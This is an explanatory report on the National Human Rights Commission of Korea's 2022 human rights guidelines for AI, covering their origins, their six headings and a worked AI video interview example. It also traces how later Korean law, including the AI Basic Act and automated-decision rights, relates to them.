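# The 2022 human rights guidelines on artificial intelligence of the National Human Rights Commission of Korea

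## Who wrote the guidelines, and why?

The Human Rights Guidelines on the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence are non-binding standards for public bodies and companies in South Korea that develop or use AI. The National Human Rights Commission of Korea, an independent state body that investigates complaints and advises on human rights, announced them on 17 May 2022. At the same time, it issued a recommendation, its term for a formal request that a public body change a law, policy or practice. The recommendation went to the Prime Minister, the Minister of Science and ICT, and the chairpersons of four regulators: the Personal Information Protection Commission, the Korea Communications Commission, the Fair Trade Commission and the Financial Services Commission.

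The commission made one request to the Prime Minister and another to the other five recipients. According to Cho's report for the newspaper Asia Economy, *Human Rights Commission Establishes AI Human Rights Guidelines... Recommends Government Compliance*, it asked the Prime Minister to coordinate and oversee the ministries so that they would base AI policy on the guidelines, and to enact or amend laws to match. It asked the other five to set policy and revise laws within their own fields, and to supervise compliance by public institutions and private companies. That supervisory role helps explain the choice of regulators, which together covered data protection, telecommunications, consumer protection and finance.

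The list also omits the Ministry of Justice, even though that ministry ran the most contested public AI project of the time. It omits the labour ministry too, although the commission's annual report for 2021 named job interviews, along with crime prediction and autonomous driving, as uses of AI that directly affect people's lives and rights. The recommendation could reach those ministries only through the Prime Minister.

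### What a recommendation can do

The commission began work on 25 November 2001, after a long campaign by a coalition of 71 civic groups. It is not part of the legislature, the judiciary or the executive. Its founding law, the *National Human Rights Commission Act* (국가인권위원회법, Ministry of Government Legislation, 2022), provides for eleven members. The National Assembly elects four, the president nominates four and the Chief Justice nominates three, and the president then formally appoints them all. Members serve three-year terms, renewable once. They can be removed against their will only after a prison sentence or, if two thirds of the members agree, because of long incapacity.

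Article 19 of the act lists the commission's tasks. The first is to study laws, bills, policies and practices that relate to human rights and to issue recommendations or opinions on them. An opinion formally states the commission's view without making a request that the recipient must answer. The sixth task covers guidelines on types of rights violation and how to recognise and prevent them, which describes the 2022 document rather well. The National Human Rights Commission of Korea's *Annual Report 2022* gives the first task, together with Article 25, as the legal basis for the commission's policy recommendations in general. By the end of that year, the commission had made 472 policy recommendations and expressed 697 opinions since its founding.

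Under Article 25, the head of a body that receives a recommendation must respect it and try to carry it out. The head must send the commission a plan for doing so within 90 days of receiving the recommendation. A head who does not intend to comply must tell the commission why, and the commission may then publish the recommendation and the reasons for refusal. The National Assembly added the 90-day deadline and the duty to give reasons in 2012. Article 25 sets no penalty for refusing or for failing to give reasons. If all six offices received the recommendation on the day of the announcement, their deadline was 15 August 2022.

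An amendment of January 2022 gave the commission the additional power to check whether bodies carry out its recommendations and to publish what it finds. It took effect on 1 July 2022, about six weeks after the commission announced the guidelines.

The commission has narrower powers over companies than over the state. Under Article 30, people can complain to it about a public body that violates their constitutional rights or discriminates against them, but they can complain about a company or private individual only for discrimination. The commission therefore can't investigate a complaint that a company misused personal data if no discrimination was involved. It may still send a policy recommendation to a private organisation, but other agencies hold the power to inspect and fine. This is a good practical reason for the commission to send guidelines on AI to regulators.

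### People without a say

The commission said it saw a need for AI standards written from a human rights perspective. In the statement that Cho reported, it argued that AI affects the whole of society, yet the people affected have no guaranteed chance to give their views or take part when others introduce AI systems, run them and make decisions with them. Two Korean controversies from the preceding eighteen months closely fit that description.

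One case concerned Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student, which the start-up Scatter Lab released on Facebook Messenger in late December 2020. Some users sexually abused the chatbot, and others circulated screenshots in which it produced hostile remarks about lesbians and disabled people. Scatter Lab announced on 11 January 2021 that it would suspend the service. By then attention had moved to the training data. The company had used private conversations from KakaoTalk, Korea's dominant messaging app. Customers of two earlier Scatter Lab products had uploaded these conversations to have their relationships analysed. The Personal Information Protection Commission put the total at about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 users.

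In April 2021 that regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, roughly 90,000 US dollars. Scatter Lab's privacy policy had mentioned the development of new services, and the company treated logging in as consent, but the regulator did not accept that this covered a chatbot. The people its customers had messaged with had not chosen to use a Scatter Lab product, and many had no way of knowing that a company held their messages.

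In the other case, the Ministry of Justice, which runs immigration control, worked with the Ministry of Science and ICT from 2019 on a system to identify and track people at airports by their faces. To train it, the Ministry of Justice gave private AI developers access to about 170 million items of face data from Korean and foreign travellers, without asking the travellers. The project became widely known only in October 2021. In April 2022 the Personal Information Protection Commission found that immigration law gave the ministry a basis for using the data, and treated the developers as the ministry's contractors. It fined the ministry 1 million won, less than 1,000 dollars, for failing to disclose the outsourcing.

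This second decision matters more for the argument behind the guidelines. In the Lee Luda case, data protection law had worked, though late. In the airport case, the regulator found the main use of the data lawful, so the law offered little to travellers who objected to that use. A demand that affected people have a say before a system goes into operation addresses this problem, which the fine did not.

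It is harder to tell how much the two cases influenced the commission. Cho mentions neither when explaining the commission's reasons, and the passage on the guidelines in the annual report for 2021 mentions misuse of technology, biased data and infringements of personal information only in general terms. Both cases were prominent in the months when the commission prepared the text, but it was already interested in AI before either controversy.

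### Earlier warnings and voluntary standards

In July 2019 the commission gave an opinion on a bill to amend the Personal Information Protection Act, Korea's general data protection law. Under the bill, companies could process pseudonymised data (data with direct identifiers removed) without consent for "scientific research". The commission warned that this term was vague enough to cover commercial reuse, and criticised the bill for having no rules on profiling. The opinion appears in the commission's 2020 collection of its decisions on information rights.

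The same volume contains the commission's first full treatment of AI, an opinion of 2 April 2020 on a bill to promote the AI industry. The bill, introduced by the lawmaker Kim Kyung-jin in November 2019, provided for state support and a national plan for the industry but had no provisions on human rights. The commission agreed that the industry deserved its own law, then described what the bill was missing.

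The commission's main worry was discrimination. An AI system learns from data that may contain social prejudice, and its developers may build in their own. The commission cited a recruitment tool at Amazon that had marked down women after learning from the records of mostly male applicants. It also cited COMPAS, an American system for assessing offenders, which by the commission's account rated Black defendants up to 77% more likely to commit a future violent crime. It raised concerns about surveillance and personal dignity, pointing to face recognition and to deepfakes, which are synthetic videos of real people. It quoted press reports that 96% of deepfakes were pornographic and that Korean women entertainers made up a quarter of the victims. The commission was also concerned about opacity, reasoning that the ability to explain a program's choices hardly matters in the board game Go but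 matters a great deal when a system's judgement affects someone's life or rights.

The commission also answered the objection that human rights principles do not belong in a law for promoting an industry. It pointed out that international standards already called for safeguards from the design stage, the stage such a law governs, and that several Korean laws of the same type, including the Framework Act on Science and Technology, already opened with a commitment to human dignity. It drafted an article for the bill that would have obliged the state, local governments and AI businesses to protect human dignity and basic rights, and to prevent discrimination and bias at every stage from development to use. It also wanted the national plan for the industry to cover human rights.

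Park reported in *Human Rights Commission Urges Inclusion of Human Rights Protection in AI Legislation* that the bill lapsed when the 20th National Assembly's term ended. Korea still had no general law on AI, and the government turned to voluntary standards.

The most important of these came in December 2020, within days of Lee Luda's release, when the Ministry of Science and ICT issued ethics standards for AI. The standards had three basic principles (human dignity, the common good of society, and the use of technology for its proper purpose) and ten requirements, including human rights, privacy, diversity, accountability, safety and transparency. The commission later used much of the same vocabulary. However, the standards created no legal duties and gave affected people nowhere to take a complaint. The Personal Information Protection Commission's *AI Personal Information Protection Self-Checklist*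 (인공지능(AI) 개인정보보호 자율점검표, 2021), published on 31 May 2021, was more practical. It listed developers' and operators' existing duties under data protection law and recommended further steps, but left them to check their own compliance.

In its annual report for 2021, the human rights commission wrote that the government's various AI guidelines and ethics standards stated general principles and went no further than self-regulation, and concluded that protecting basic rights required regulation. It contrasted this with developments abroad, citing the European Union's proposed AI law and a report on privacy in the digital age by the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, both from 2021. (The annual report attributes the EU proposal to the European Parliament, but the European Commission put it forward, in April 2021.) The EU proposal sorted AI systems by risk and attached heavier duties to the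 riskier ones. The High Commissioner called for a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that pose a serious risk to human rights until adequate safeguards exist. The Korean commission took both to show that other institutions were moving towards regulatory safeguards.

### From study to announcement

The drafting began with a 2021 research project on human rights guidelines for the development and use of AI. The commission said the project was meant to identify the core human rights criteria that future legislation would need and the mechanisms that could put them into practice. The planned guidelines themselves would not be legally binding.

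The annual report lists what the guidelines were to contain: transparency and a duty to explain, the rights of people whose data a system uses, a ban on discrimination, human rights impact assessments, and risk grades with accompanying laws and institutions. Five of the six headings that Cho reported in May 2022 match items on that list. The other, on human dignity, autonomy and diversity, comes first in the published version. Most of the structure was evidently settled during the research project, before the final drafting.

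Much less is known about whom the commission consulted. During 2021 it convened a forum of outside experts on information rights three times. The forum discussed data protection reform, a UN resolution on new technologies and the information rights part of the next national human rights plan. The annual report does not connect the forum with the guidelines, so its meetings should not be treated as a consultation on the draft. No record shows that affected people took part in writing the guidelines, although their exclusion was the document's stated concern.

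The date of the decision and the body that made it are also uncertain. Cho's report gives only the date of the announcement. Earlier practice does not show which body decided, because the full commission adopted the 2019 opinion on data protection, while the standing committee, made up of the chairperson and the three full-time members, issued the 2020 opinion on AI. Which body decided matters because the full commission normally needs a majority of its serving members, whereas the standing committee needs only three votes.

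The commission may have adopted the guidelines under one president and announced them under the next, since Yoon Suk-yeol succeeded Moon Jae-in on 10 May 2022, one week before the announcement. The commission's members serve fixed terms, so the change of president did not affect its membership, but it did affect the government that had to respond. The commission wanted the Prime Minister to coordinate the whole effort, but on 17 May a deputy was acting in the post while Yoon's nominee, Han Duck-soo, waited for the National Assembly's approval.

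## What do the guidelines ask for?

The guidelines start from a basic principle: AI must serve human dignity and the right to pursue happiness, and it must not infringe individual autonomy. Cho reports this principle and the six headings under which the commission arranged its demands:

1. human dignity, individual autonomy and diversity
2. transparency and the duty to explain
3. the right to self-determination
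4. the prohibition of discrimination
5. human rights impact assessments for AI
6. risk grades, and the laws and institutions to go with them

This account of the provisions relies on Cho's press summary, which leaves out the conditions attached to each duty, such as when a person can demand an explanation, how developers should check data for bias, or which uses the commission wanted to ban. The headings show which problems the commission wanted dealt with, but not how strictly.

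### Who has to act, and when

The guidelines address public bodies and companies. The commission hoped they would protect human rights throughout the development and use of AI, so they cover the company that builds a system as well as the organisation that buys and runs it.

Cho does not report how the commission divided the duties between those who develop AI and those who use it. The division matters because, if both owe every duty, each can blame the other for a failure. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool, for example, usually can't inspect the developer's training data, and the developer never meets the patient who wants to know why the tool missed a tumour.

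In April 2021, the Ministry of the Interior and Safety released a draft guide for officials introducing AI, which shows how duties can be divided across the stages of a system's life. *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes these duties. The guide called for a data plan and an ethics review at the planning stage. Officials were to choose a model and evaluate its performance during development, then watch for malfunctions and plan for retraining once the system was running. The ministry had still not adopted the draft by the end of 2024.

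### The six headings

The first heading has the strongest basis in the constitution. Article 10 of the South Korean constitution guarantees human dignity and the right to pursue happiness and obliges the state to protect basic rights. The guidelines' basic principle closely follows its wording. Autonomy is the only part of the heading for which Cho reports a prohibition, but infringing autonomy could mean manipulating people, pressuring them into a choice, or making a decision that they or another human ought to make. Diversity is even harder to turn into a duty. The science ministry's 2020 ethics standards had already named dignity and diversity without defining what an organisation must do about either.

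The second heading covers two different duties, transparency and explanation. An organisation is transparent if the public can find out, even before anyone uses the system, that it uses AI, for what purpose and broadly how. Explanation comes after a decision, when the organisation tells a particular person why the system reached a particular result. Both help people contest what happens to them. The commission's 2020 opinion on AI suggests a stronger duty to explain when more is at stake, but the heading alone doesn't specify a threshold.

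In Korean constitutional law, self-determination covers many kinds of personal choice. It also has a narrower form, informational self-determination, which the Constitutional Court recognised in 2005 as the right to decide when, to whom and how far others may disclose and use one's information. The narrower meaning fits the third heading better, because the commission's 2021 plan for the guidelines had an item on the rights of people whose data a system uses and no other item on self-determination. On that reading, anyone who collects or uses personal data must respect this right, starting with the collection of training data. It is less certain whether the heading also lets people refuse a decision made by AI.

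The fourth heading rests on the right to equality, which Article 11 of the constitution protects. When the commission published the guidelines, Korea had laws against discrimination on particular grounds, such as disability and age, but no comprehensive anti-discrimination law. The commission's founding act partly fills this gap. It defines discrimination as unfavourable treatment without reasonable cause on a long list of grounds, including sex, disability, age, region of origin and physical appearance, and it expressly covers recruitment. A developer could use that list to decide which groups to test. The definition does not specify how large a difference between groups is too large, or when a statistical pattern counts as a reasonable cause.

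A human rights impact assessment is a structured check of how a system may harm people's rights and how to prevent or repair the harm. It supports all the other headings, since an organisation is unlikely to find discrimination or loss of autonomy without looking for it. To prevent harm, the assessment has to come before the system is used, and it needs repeating when the system or its purpose changes. Cho's summary doesn't make clear who carries it out.

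Chang Yeo-kyung directs the Institute for Digital Rights, a Korean advocacy group, and is the first author of the 2025 report. In Kim's 2026 interview, *The Rights of "Affected Persons"* ("영향받는 자"의 권리), Chang argues that assessments work only if affected persons take part democratically. Affected persons are those whose rights or interests an AI system affects, whether or not they use it, such as a patient whose scan a diagnostic tool analyzes. Chang also objects to leaving assessment to a ministry with an industrial outlook, and considers the human rights commission's involvement essential. This is consistent with the commission's complaint that affected people have no guaranteed say. The commission later published its own assessment tool.

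The sixth heading is mainly addressed to the state, since only the state can enact laws and create supervisory institutions. The risk grades resemble those in the EU proposal that the commission cited in 2021, which had a short list of banned practices at the top of its scale. The commission clearly admired the approach, but that doesn't show it wanted the same bans. A grading system also needs a rule for who assigns the grades, because developers who grade their own products have a reason to choose low ones.

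### Duties without a heading of their own

Supervision has no separate heading because the recommendation left it to the regulators. The experience of one regulator, the Fair Trade Commission, shows how hard supervision can be. In 2020 it found that Naver, the country's largest search portal, had illegally favoured its own shopping services, and fined it 26.6 billion won. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of digital rights groups, says that investigations into companies' proprietary algorithms normally take a long time and that violations are difficult to prove. A regulator supervising compliance with the guidelines would face the same problems and have no binding rule to enforce.

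Human intervention fits most naturally under autonomy or risk grading. Korean administrative law already had a rule on it when the commission wrote the guidelines. Under Article 20 of the General Act on Public Administration, an authority may use a fully automated system to issue an official decision only where the authority has no discretion. This is a usable test for when a human must make the decision.

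Yang Seung-yeop, a researcher at the Korea Labor Institute, takes a similar position on the workplace in *Labour Law Issues of AI and Policy Tasks* (인공지능의 노동법 이슈와 정책 과제). Yang accepts that AI may use quantitative measures to select employees for transfer or dismissal. But Korean courts ask whether such a measure is justified, and Yang argues that a human must make this final judgement.

Yang's argument also applies to accountability. If nobody is held responsible when an AI system makes an unlawful decision, the employer avoids labour law. The same risk arises whenever an organisation blames a supplier's software, so a standard for AI needs to name the person or body responsible for the result.

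A complaint to the commission may lead to no more than another recommendation. Compensation or an order to remake the decision would have to come from a court or from legislation under the sixth heading.

### An illustration: an AI video interview

Suppose a public body has 1,000 applicants for office jobs. Each applicant records answers to set questions, and a supplier's software scores the recordings. The body invites the 340 highest scorers to meet a human panel and rejects the rest. Korean public institutions do use AI in recruitment, and Chang and colleagues list its use without proper assessment of risk and performance among the main Korean controversies over AI.

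Under the heading on dignity, autonomy and diversity, the body has reason to worry about how the software scores people. If it rewards steady eye contact and fluent speech, it may mark down an applicant with a stammer or facial paralysis whose answers are excellent. Offering another format would help. It is less clear whether the body may let the software reject 660 people before any human has seen them. A strict reading of autonomy rules that out, but a looser one allows it if applicants can ask for a review.

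For transparency, the body clearly has to tell applicants that software will score them, but how much more it must say is open. It might state that the software analyses the content of answers and ignores faces, or it might publish the weight of each factor. Planned official guidelines on AI hiring, which The Korea Times (2024) reported in May of that year, were more specific about timing and remedy. Applicants could reject an AI result if the employer had not adequately informed them of the evaluation method beforehand. Yang recommends that employers also give applicants feedback on their results. According to Yang, job seekers trust AI to be fair but feel uneasy because they can't see how it works.

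Self-determination raises the question of consent. Yang would base applicants' right to know on their right to consent to AI evaluation. But an applicant who must accept the video interview or give up the job has little choice, and Chang and colleagues note that citizens generally have no alternative to a public body's AI system. Consent would mean more if the body offered a human interview on equal terms. The body would also have to say whether the supplier may keep the recordings to train its software. The self-determination heading supports an applicant's claim to control this use of the recordings more clearly than a right to a human interviewer.

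The ban on discrimination is hard to measure, though it sounds like the clearest of the six. Suppose 600 of the applicants are men and 400 are women, and the software passes 240 men and 100 women. The pass rate is 40% for men and 25% for women, so the women's rate is 0.625 of the men's. Under American hiring guidelines from 1978, a ratio below 0.8 counted as evidence of adverse impact, so the software fails that test. But if experienced human interviewers would have chosen the same 340 people, the software would get a perfect score on a test of agreement with human judgement, even if the interviewers were prejudiced. The heading doesn't specify which test to use, so the body has to choose.

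The body should carry out the impact assessment before signing the contract, while it can still choose another supplier or drop the idea. A supplier that does the assessment has an interest in a good result, but the body may lack the skill to do it. The interior ministry's draft guide recognised that officials struggled to select suppliers and inspect their work because there were no common standards for evaluating AI performance. Disabled people's organisations and former applicants could explain how the interview goes wrong for the person in front of the camera, which neither the supplier nor the body knows.

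Under the last heading, there is a strong case for grading AI job interviews as high risk, since the commission had singled out job interviews in its annual report for 2021. A high grade might mean an outside audit, human review of every rejection, or a ban on scoring facial expressions. These would produce very different recruitment processes, and the choice between them belongs to the lawmakers the commission asked to act.

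### What an auditor could check

Some of these duties would be easy to audit. An auditor can check whether applicants received notice, whether the body completed an impact assessment before it used the software, and whether anyone compared pass rates between groups. Dignity and diversity can guide the design of a system, but they are harder to audit because two auditors could examine the same interview and disagree about whether it respects these principles.

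If the guidelines are to work as a standard, each duty needs firm wording. An interior ministry rule on AI, quoted by Chang and colleagues, shows why. It requires agencies to give prior notice, but only to "strive to guarantee" the rights to refuse, to object and to demand an explanation. A breach of the notice duty is easier to prove, because an agency can almost always claim that it strove to guarantee the other rights. The rule also covers only online government services, so it probably wouldn't apply to a body's own recruitment.

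An auditor also needs records. Another Korean law, the Framework Act on Intelligence Informatization, allows the science minister to set minimum safety measures for such systems, including keeping access and operation logs. Chang and colleagues found no sign that the minister had done so. Without logs, the body in the example might be unable to show which version of the software scored an applicant, and nobody could reconstruct the decision.

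Some of the duties also make others harder to meet. To find out whether the software disadvantages disabled applicants, the body must know who is disabled, and many applicants will reasonably prefer not to tell an employer. It could make disclosure voluntary, keep the information from the recruiters and use it only for the test. The body could then check for bias while respecting applicants' self-determination, though the check would be less accurate if few people answered.

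Explaining a decision may conflict with protecting trade secrets. A supplier will resist publishing the details of its scoring method, and full disclosure would also help applicants practise for the system. Much of this conflict can be avoided by giving people only the information they need. A rejected applicant needs the main reasons for the result and enough information to challenge a mistake. A regulator may need the model, the test results and a description of the training data, which it can examine in confidence. In the interview with Kim, Chang asks for a right to an explanation and a duty on companies to document their systems, backed by investigative powers for regulators. A public body can secure part of this itself by writing access for auditors into the contract and refusing to buy from a supplier that won't agree.

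## How did ministries and others respond, and what did the commission do next?

There is no known dated reply from any of the six offices, and no known statement by the commission on whether any of them accepted its recommendation. The commission normally classes replies as accepted, partly accepted or refused. It bases this on the plan a body submits, often before the body has changed anything, so even acceptance by all six offices would mainly have been evidence that they intended to act on the recommendation. The lack of a published refusal doesn't imply acceptance, because the commission may publish refusals but doesn't have to.

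The offices' later actions are weak evidence of how they replied. On 4 August 2022, eleven days before the likely deadline, the Financial Services Commission announced measures to promote AI in finance and build trust in it. It may have been continuing its own earlier work rather than complying with the human rights commission's guidelines, because it had already issued AI guidelines for financial firms in July 2021, ten months before the human rights commission announced its own.

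The government's five-year national human rights plan, which the Ministry of Justice coordinates, calls for similar caution. Seung-joo Park (2024) reported in *S. Korea*, for the news agency News1, that the ministry released the fourth plan in March 2024. That was almost two years after the recommendation and more than a year late, since the plan covers 2023 to 2027. Its new chapter on digital rights is a sign that these rights had gained a place in general human rights policy, but the chapter is not a reply to the 2022 recommendation, which did not go to the Ministry of Justice.

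The recipients of the recommendation have changed since then. A new media regulator replaced the Korea Communications Commission in October 2025. Much of the coordination that the human rights commission wanted from the Prime Minister now falls to the National AI Strategy Committee. President Lee Jae-myung chairs the committee, which his government launched in September 2025. Anyone trying to revive the recommendation today would need to approach this committee, which did not receive the original.

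### Reception of the guidelines and of Korean AI policy

There is little public comment on the guidelines themselves. The Asia Pacific Forum, the regional network of national human rights institutions, offers them for download on its *NHRCK recommendation* page, with a one-sentence description but no assessment. The listing made the text easier for the commission's counterparts to find. It is unclear how Korean companies and legal scholars received the guidelines.

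Civil society groups have been far more outspoken about Korean AI policy in general, especially about the AI Basic Act, the country's general law on AI, which took effect on 22 January 2026. Their complaints relate only indirectly to the guidelines, but several concern the same problems.

AI Civil Action, a Korean campaign, complains that the Ministry of Science and ICT led the drafting of the law and excluded civil society. It says the ministry didn't consult the human rights commission even on the provisions for assessing AI's impact on basic rights. The campaign makes these complaints in *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 1)*, an interview published by the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation. In Kim's interview on 5 January 2026, Chang Yeo-kyung likewise describes a rushed process led by the ministry and industry, with too little discussion with experts on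 information rights.

Both accounts come from campaigners who wanted a different law, and the ministry would no doubt describe events differently. The commission did send its own opinions on AI bills, but this is much weaker than being consulted, because the drafters can leave an opinion unread. If the campaigners are right, the ministry repeated in lawmaking the exclusion that the commission had criticised in 2022.

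Chang mainly objects that the act exempts organisations that use AI in their own work, such as hospitals and employers. The guidelines, by contrast, address those who use AI as well as those who develop it. This matters to patients and job applicants, who deal with the hospital or employer and may never learn who built the software. A practical argument for the exemption is that a small clinic can't examine a diagnostic model the way its developer can. But even without access to the model, the clinic could still tell patients that it uses the tool and have a doctor check the result.

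Chang also wants people to have data rights that the guidelines' headings do not clearly promise, including the right to find out that a developer has used their data to train AI and the right to opt out. These rights would have helped the people whose messages were used to train Lee Luda. They would be hard to honour, however, because a developer that holds messages without names may not know whom to notify. Removing one person's influence from a trained model is also difficult, so opting out works best before training begins. Chang also asks for rights concerning the long-term effects of AI in particular sectors, a subject that is not among the guidelines' six headings.

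APC's 2025 report on Korea lists further disputes over the act, including the absence of any banned AI systems, weak penalties, poor remedies for affected people and an exemption for defence and national security. The government has generally answered that the industry needs support and that regulation should stay at the minimum necessary. That is a coherent position on industrial policy, but it doesn't answer the complaint about remedies, because a person whom an AI system has wrongly rejected still needs somewhere to take the case.

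None of this is a verdict on the guidelines. Chang's insistence that the commission take part in impact assessments suggests that at least one prominent campaigner trusts the commission more than the ministry, but Chang could trust it without approving of the guidelines.

### The facial recognition recommendation

In January 2023 the commission asked the Prime Minister to halt the use of facial recognition by public bodies until a law sets limits on it. It also sent the Speaker of the National Assembly an opinion on the need for legislation. Its main concern was real-time remote recognition in public places, where cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a database. This raises much larger problems than unlocking a phone with one's own face, because such a system can follow people across a city without their knowledge, and people who expect to be identified may stay away from a demonstration.

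In December 2021 the press reported that the city of Bucheon, west of Seoul, planned to trace the movements of people with COVID-19 by running facial recognition on footage from more than 10,000 security cameras. The Ministry of Science and ICT was helping to fund the project. The ministry had also worked on the airport system, and it received the guidelines in May 2022.

In the recommendation, the commission also specified which uses of AI it considered too risky to allow under existing law, which the headings of the guidelines had not done. Under a moratorium, a public body could no longer use facial recognition on the basis of a general power, such as the immigration law behind the airport project. It would have to wait until the National Assembly had debated the technology and specified who may use it, for what purpose and with what safeguards.

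Police and other agencies have a reasonable objection, because a halt also blocks uses that most people would support, such as finding a missing child. However, the commission asked for a pause until legislation is in place, and a law could permit exceptions. The main weakness of this approach is that it depends on the National Assembly. If the Assembly doesn't act, the temporary halt either becomes permanent or erodes as agencies lose patience. It is unclear how the Prime Minister replied.

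Also in 2023, the commission published a commentary on the guidelines and sent it to the National Assembly. A commentary can add detail to short provisions, but it is no more binding than the guidelines themselves. The Assembly had not been among the six offices in 2022. It was a sensible recipient because much of what the commission wanted required legislation, and the Assembly's science committee was working on AI bills at the time.

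### The human rights impact assessment tool

The commission's most practical follow-up was a tool for carrying out the human rights impact assessments that the guidelines call for. The commission dates the work to 2023 but announced the tool in 2024. It asked the Minister of Science and ICT to promote the tool's use until the law provides for such assessments. The commission intended the tool for any AI that public bodies develop or plan to use, whatever the risk, but only for high-risk AI in the private sector. This distinction is sensible because people can often choose another company but rarely another public authority.

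The tool has 72 questions in four stages: planning and preparation, analysis and evaluation, improvement and remedy, and disclosure and review. The AI video interview from the previous section helps show what each stage is for.

Planning comes first because an assessor has to know what the system is for and whom it affects. In the example, the people affected include all 1,000 applicants and those who never apply because they can't record a video or expect the software to mark them down. The public body will miss the people who never applied if it considers only those who completed the interview. At this stage it should also decide who will carry out the assessment and which outsiders to consult.

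In the analysis stage, the assessor identifies possible harms and judges their severity. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, the main international standard for companies, severity depends on how grave a harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be put right. An unfair rejection is grave for someone who needs the job, and software can repeat the same mistake with hundreds of applicants. The rejection is also hard to reverse once another person has started work. The public body would therefore have reason to treat the interview as a serious risk even if the software made few errors.

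The third stage covers improvement and remedy. To improve the system, the body might stop scoring eye contact or have a person review every rejection. Remedy is for applicants the system has already harmed, and might mean a new interview. Many risk checks cover only improvement, but including remedy makes the assessor consider what happens when the precautions fail.

Disclosure and review come last. If the body publishes its findings, applicants and advocacy groups can challenge them, which is a useful check on an organisation that has assessed its own purchase. Review is necessary because the supplier may update the software, or the body may start using it for promotions. Organisations will probably resist disclosure most, since an honest assessment records weaknesses that a rejected applicant could cite in court.

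The tool's influence is hard to judge because it is unclear how the minister replied or whether any public body or company has completed an assessment with it. Without recorded cases, nobody can tell whether the 72 questions help an organisation find problems it would otherwise miss, or how long they take to answer. A few published assessments of ordinary public systems would be more persuasive than further guidance.

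### A second assessment guide

The Ministry of Science and ICT released its own guideline on AI impact assessment on 22 January 2026, the day the AI Basic Act took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea*, an entry in a database of digital regulation. The database lists the guideline as under deliberation from 15 January 2025, so the ministry had about a year in which it could have consulted the commission.

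The ministry's guideline has three stages: preparation, the main assessment and follow-up. Its appendices contain an assessment form with worked examples, illustrations of how different AI functions can cause harm, information on available support, and answers to common questions. These are especially helpful to small companies new to such assessments. Another section explains how the assessment relates to other impact assessments. Organisations need that advice because Korean data protection law already requires public bodies to assess the privacy risks of large collections of personal data.

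The two documents differ most in whom they expect to carry out the assessment. The ministry's guideline is for AI businesses that offer products or services using high-impact AI, the act's category for systems that may seriously affect life, safety or basic rights. Article 35 of the act requires these businesses only to "make efforts" to assess the effects on basic rights beforehand. A public body that wants to use high-impact AI must give priority to products that have undergone an assessment, but the article doesn't require it to carry one out itself.

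In the interview example, the supplier would probably assess the software once and show the result to every customer. This saves effort, and the supplier knows the software best. But it can't know how each public body will set the pass mark, or whether staff there will review rejections. The commission's tool covers these decisions because it is also meant for the body that uses the system. It would be better to use both, with the supplier assessing the product and the public body assessing its own recruitment process.

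### From general standards to the workplace

The commission plans to carry out a survey on AI and labour rights in 2026. Its original recommendation left a gap on work and was not sent to the labour ministry. Besides recruitment, employers can use AI to allocate shifts, monitor performance and select people for dismissal. An employee who objects risks more than a customer who can switch to another company.

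A survey could supply evidence that the guidelines lacked, such as how many workers know that software evaluates them and whether any have been able to challenge a result. Collecting workers' accounts would also let the people affected take part in the process. It is unclear what the survey has found so far. If it leads to a new recommendation, the commission could this time send it to the labour ministry as well.

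## How much of what the guidelines asked for is now in Korean law?

Korean law now contains some version of most of what the commission asked for in 2022, but the new duties fall mainly on companies that supply AI. People assessed by AI systems that others use, such as job applicants and patients, have gained less. Their most useful new rights come from Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act, in force since 15 March 2024. The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and in August 2026 the government adopted voluntary ethics principles.

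| Heading in the guidelines | Closest rule in late 2026 | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity, autonomy and diversity | Human supervision of high-impact AI (AI Basic Act, Article 34) | Mandatory for suppliers |
| Transparency and explanation | Notice and labelling (AI Basic Act, Article 31); explanation of automated decisions (Article 37-2) | Mandatory |
| Self-determination | Right to refuse some automated decisions (Article 37-2) | Mandatory, with exceptions |
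| No discrimination | No specific duty in the AI Basic Act; covered in the 2026 ethics principles | Voluntary, though older discrimination laws still apply |
| Human rights impact assessment | Assessment of high-impact AI (AI Basic Act, Article 35) | Suppliers must only "make efforts" |
| Risk grades, laws and institutions | High-impact category (Articles 33 and 34); safety duties for the most powerful systems (Article 32); no banned uses | Mandatory for suppliers |

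The overlap isn't evidence that the guidelines influenced the law, and no known source credits them with any of these rules. Sangchul Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, does count the commission and citizen groups among the key players in making the AI Basic Act. But Park also describes the act as a milder version of the EU's AI law, and the commission had drawn on the EU proposal too, so some of the resemblance may come from that shared model.

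### Refusing an automated decision

Article 37-2 applies when an organisation uses a fully automated system to process personal data and make a decision about someone. That person can demand an explanation, and can refuse the decision if it significantly affects their rights or duties. In May 2024, the Personal Information Protection Commission proposed tests for whether a decision is fully automated and whether its effect is significant. The law firm Hwawoo summarised the draft standards in *「자동화된 결정에 대한 조치기준」 행정예고* (2024).

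Under the draft, a decision is fully automated if nobody with proper authority played a substantial and meaningful part in it. In the video interview example, if software rejects 660 applicants before anyone watches a recording, those rejections would be fully automated. They probably still would be if a recruiter merely signed off the list, but they wouldn't be if the recruiter watched the recordings and could overrule the scores.

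The significance of the effect depends on whether the decision concerns life or physical safety, takes away a right, imposes a lasting restriction or is hard to undo. A rejected job applicant could argue that the decision is hard to undo, though the draft doesn't specify whether hiring decisions are.

After a valid refusal, the organisation must either stop applying the decision and tell the person, or have a human redo the decision and report the result. A refusal therefore does not guarantee the applicant an interview. An applicant who asks for an explanation of a significant decision should get one about their own case. For less serious decisions, the organisation can rely on information it has already published. People can also ask for a review and have their data corrected. The organisation may turn down these requests for good reason, after weighing the interests on both sides. An organisation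 that violates these rights can be fined up to 30 million won, roughly 20,000 US dollars.

The right to refuse has broad exceptions. It doesn't apply to decisions based on the person's consent, a specific legal provision or a contract with the person. An employer that gets every applicant to agree to automated scoring may remove their right to refuse, leaving them only the rights to an explanation and a review.

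Article 37-2 also excludes automatic administrative decisions under Article 20 of the General Act on Public Administration. Chang and colleagues report that the reason is that people can already challenge such decisions under the laws on administrative procedure and litigation. The exclusion was narrow in practice, because by late 2024 only one law, on accepting import declarations for food, provided for such decisions. Article 37-2 still covers other automated decisions by public bodies.

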